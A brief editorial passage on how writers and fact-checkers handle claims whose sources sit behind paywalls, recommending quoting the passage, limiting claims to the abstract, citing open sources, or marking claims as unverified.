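When a source is behind a paywall, the writer can often solve the problem more easily than the checker. A writer who has read the source can supply the relevant passage and the text around it. If only the abstract is available, the writer can limit the claim to what the abstract contains or cite another source that readers can open. If a claim matters to the conclusion and none of this is possible, someone has to obtain the source, or the report should present the claim as unverified.
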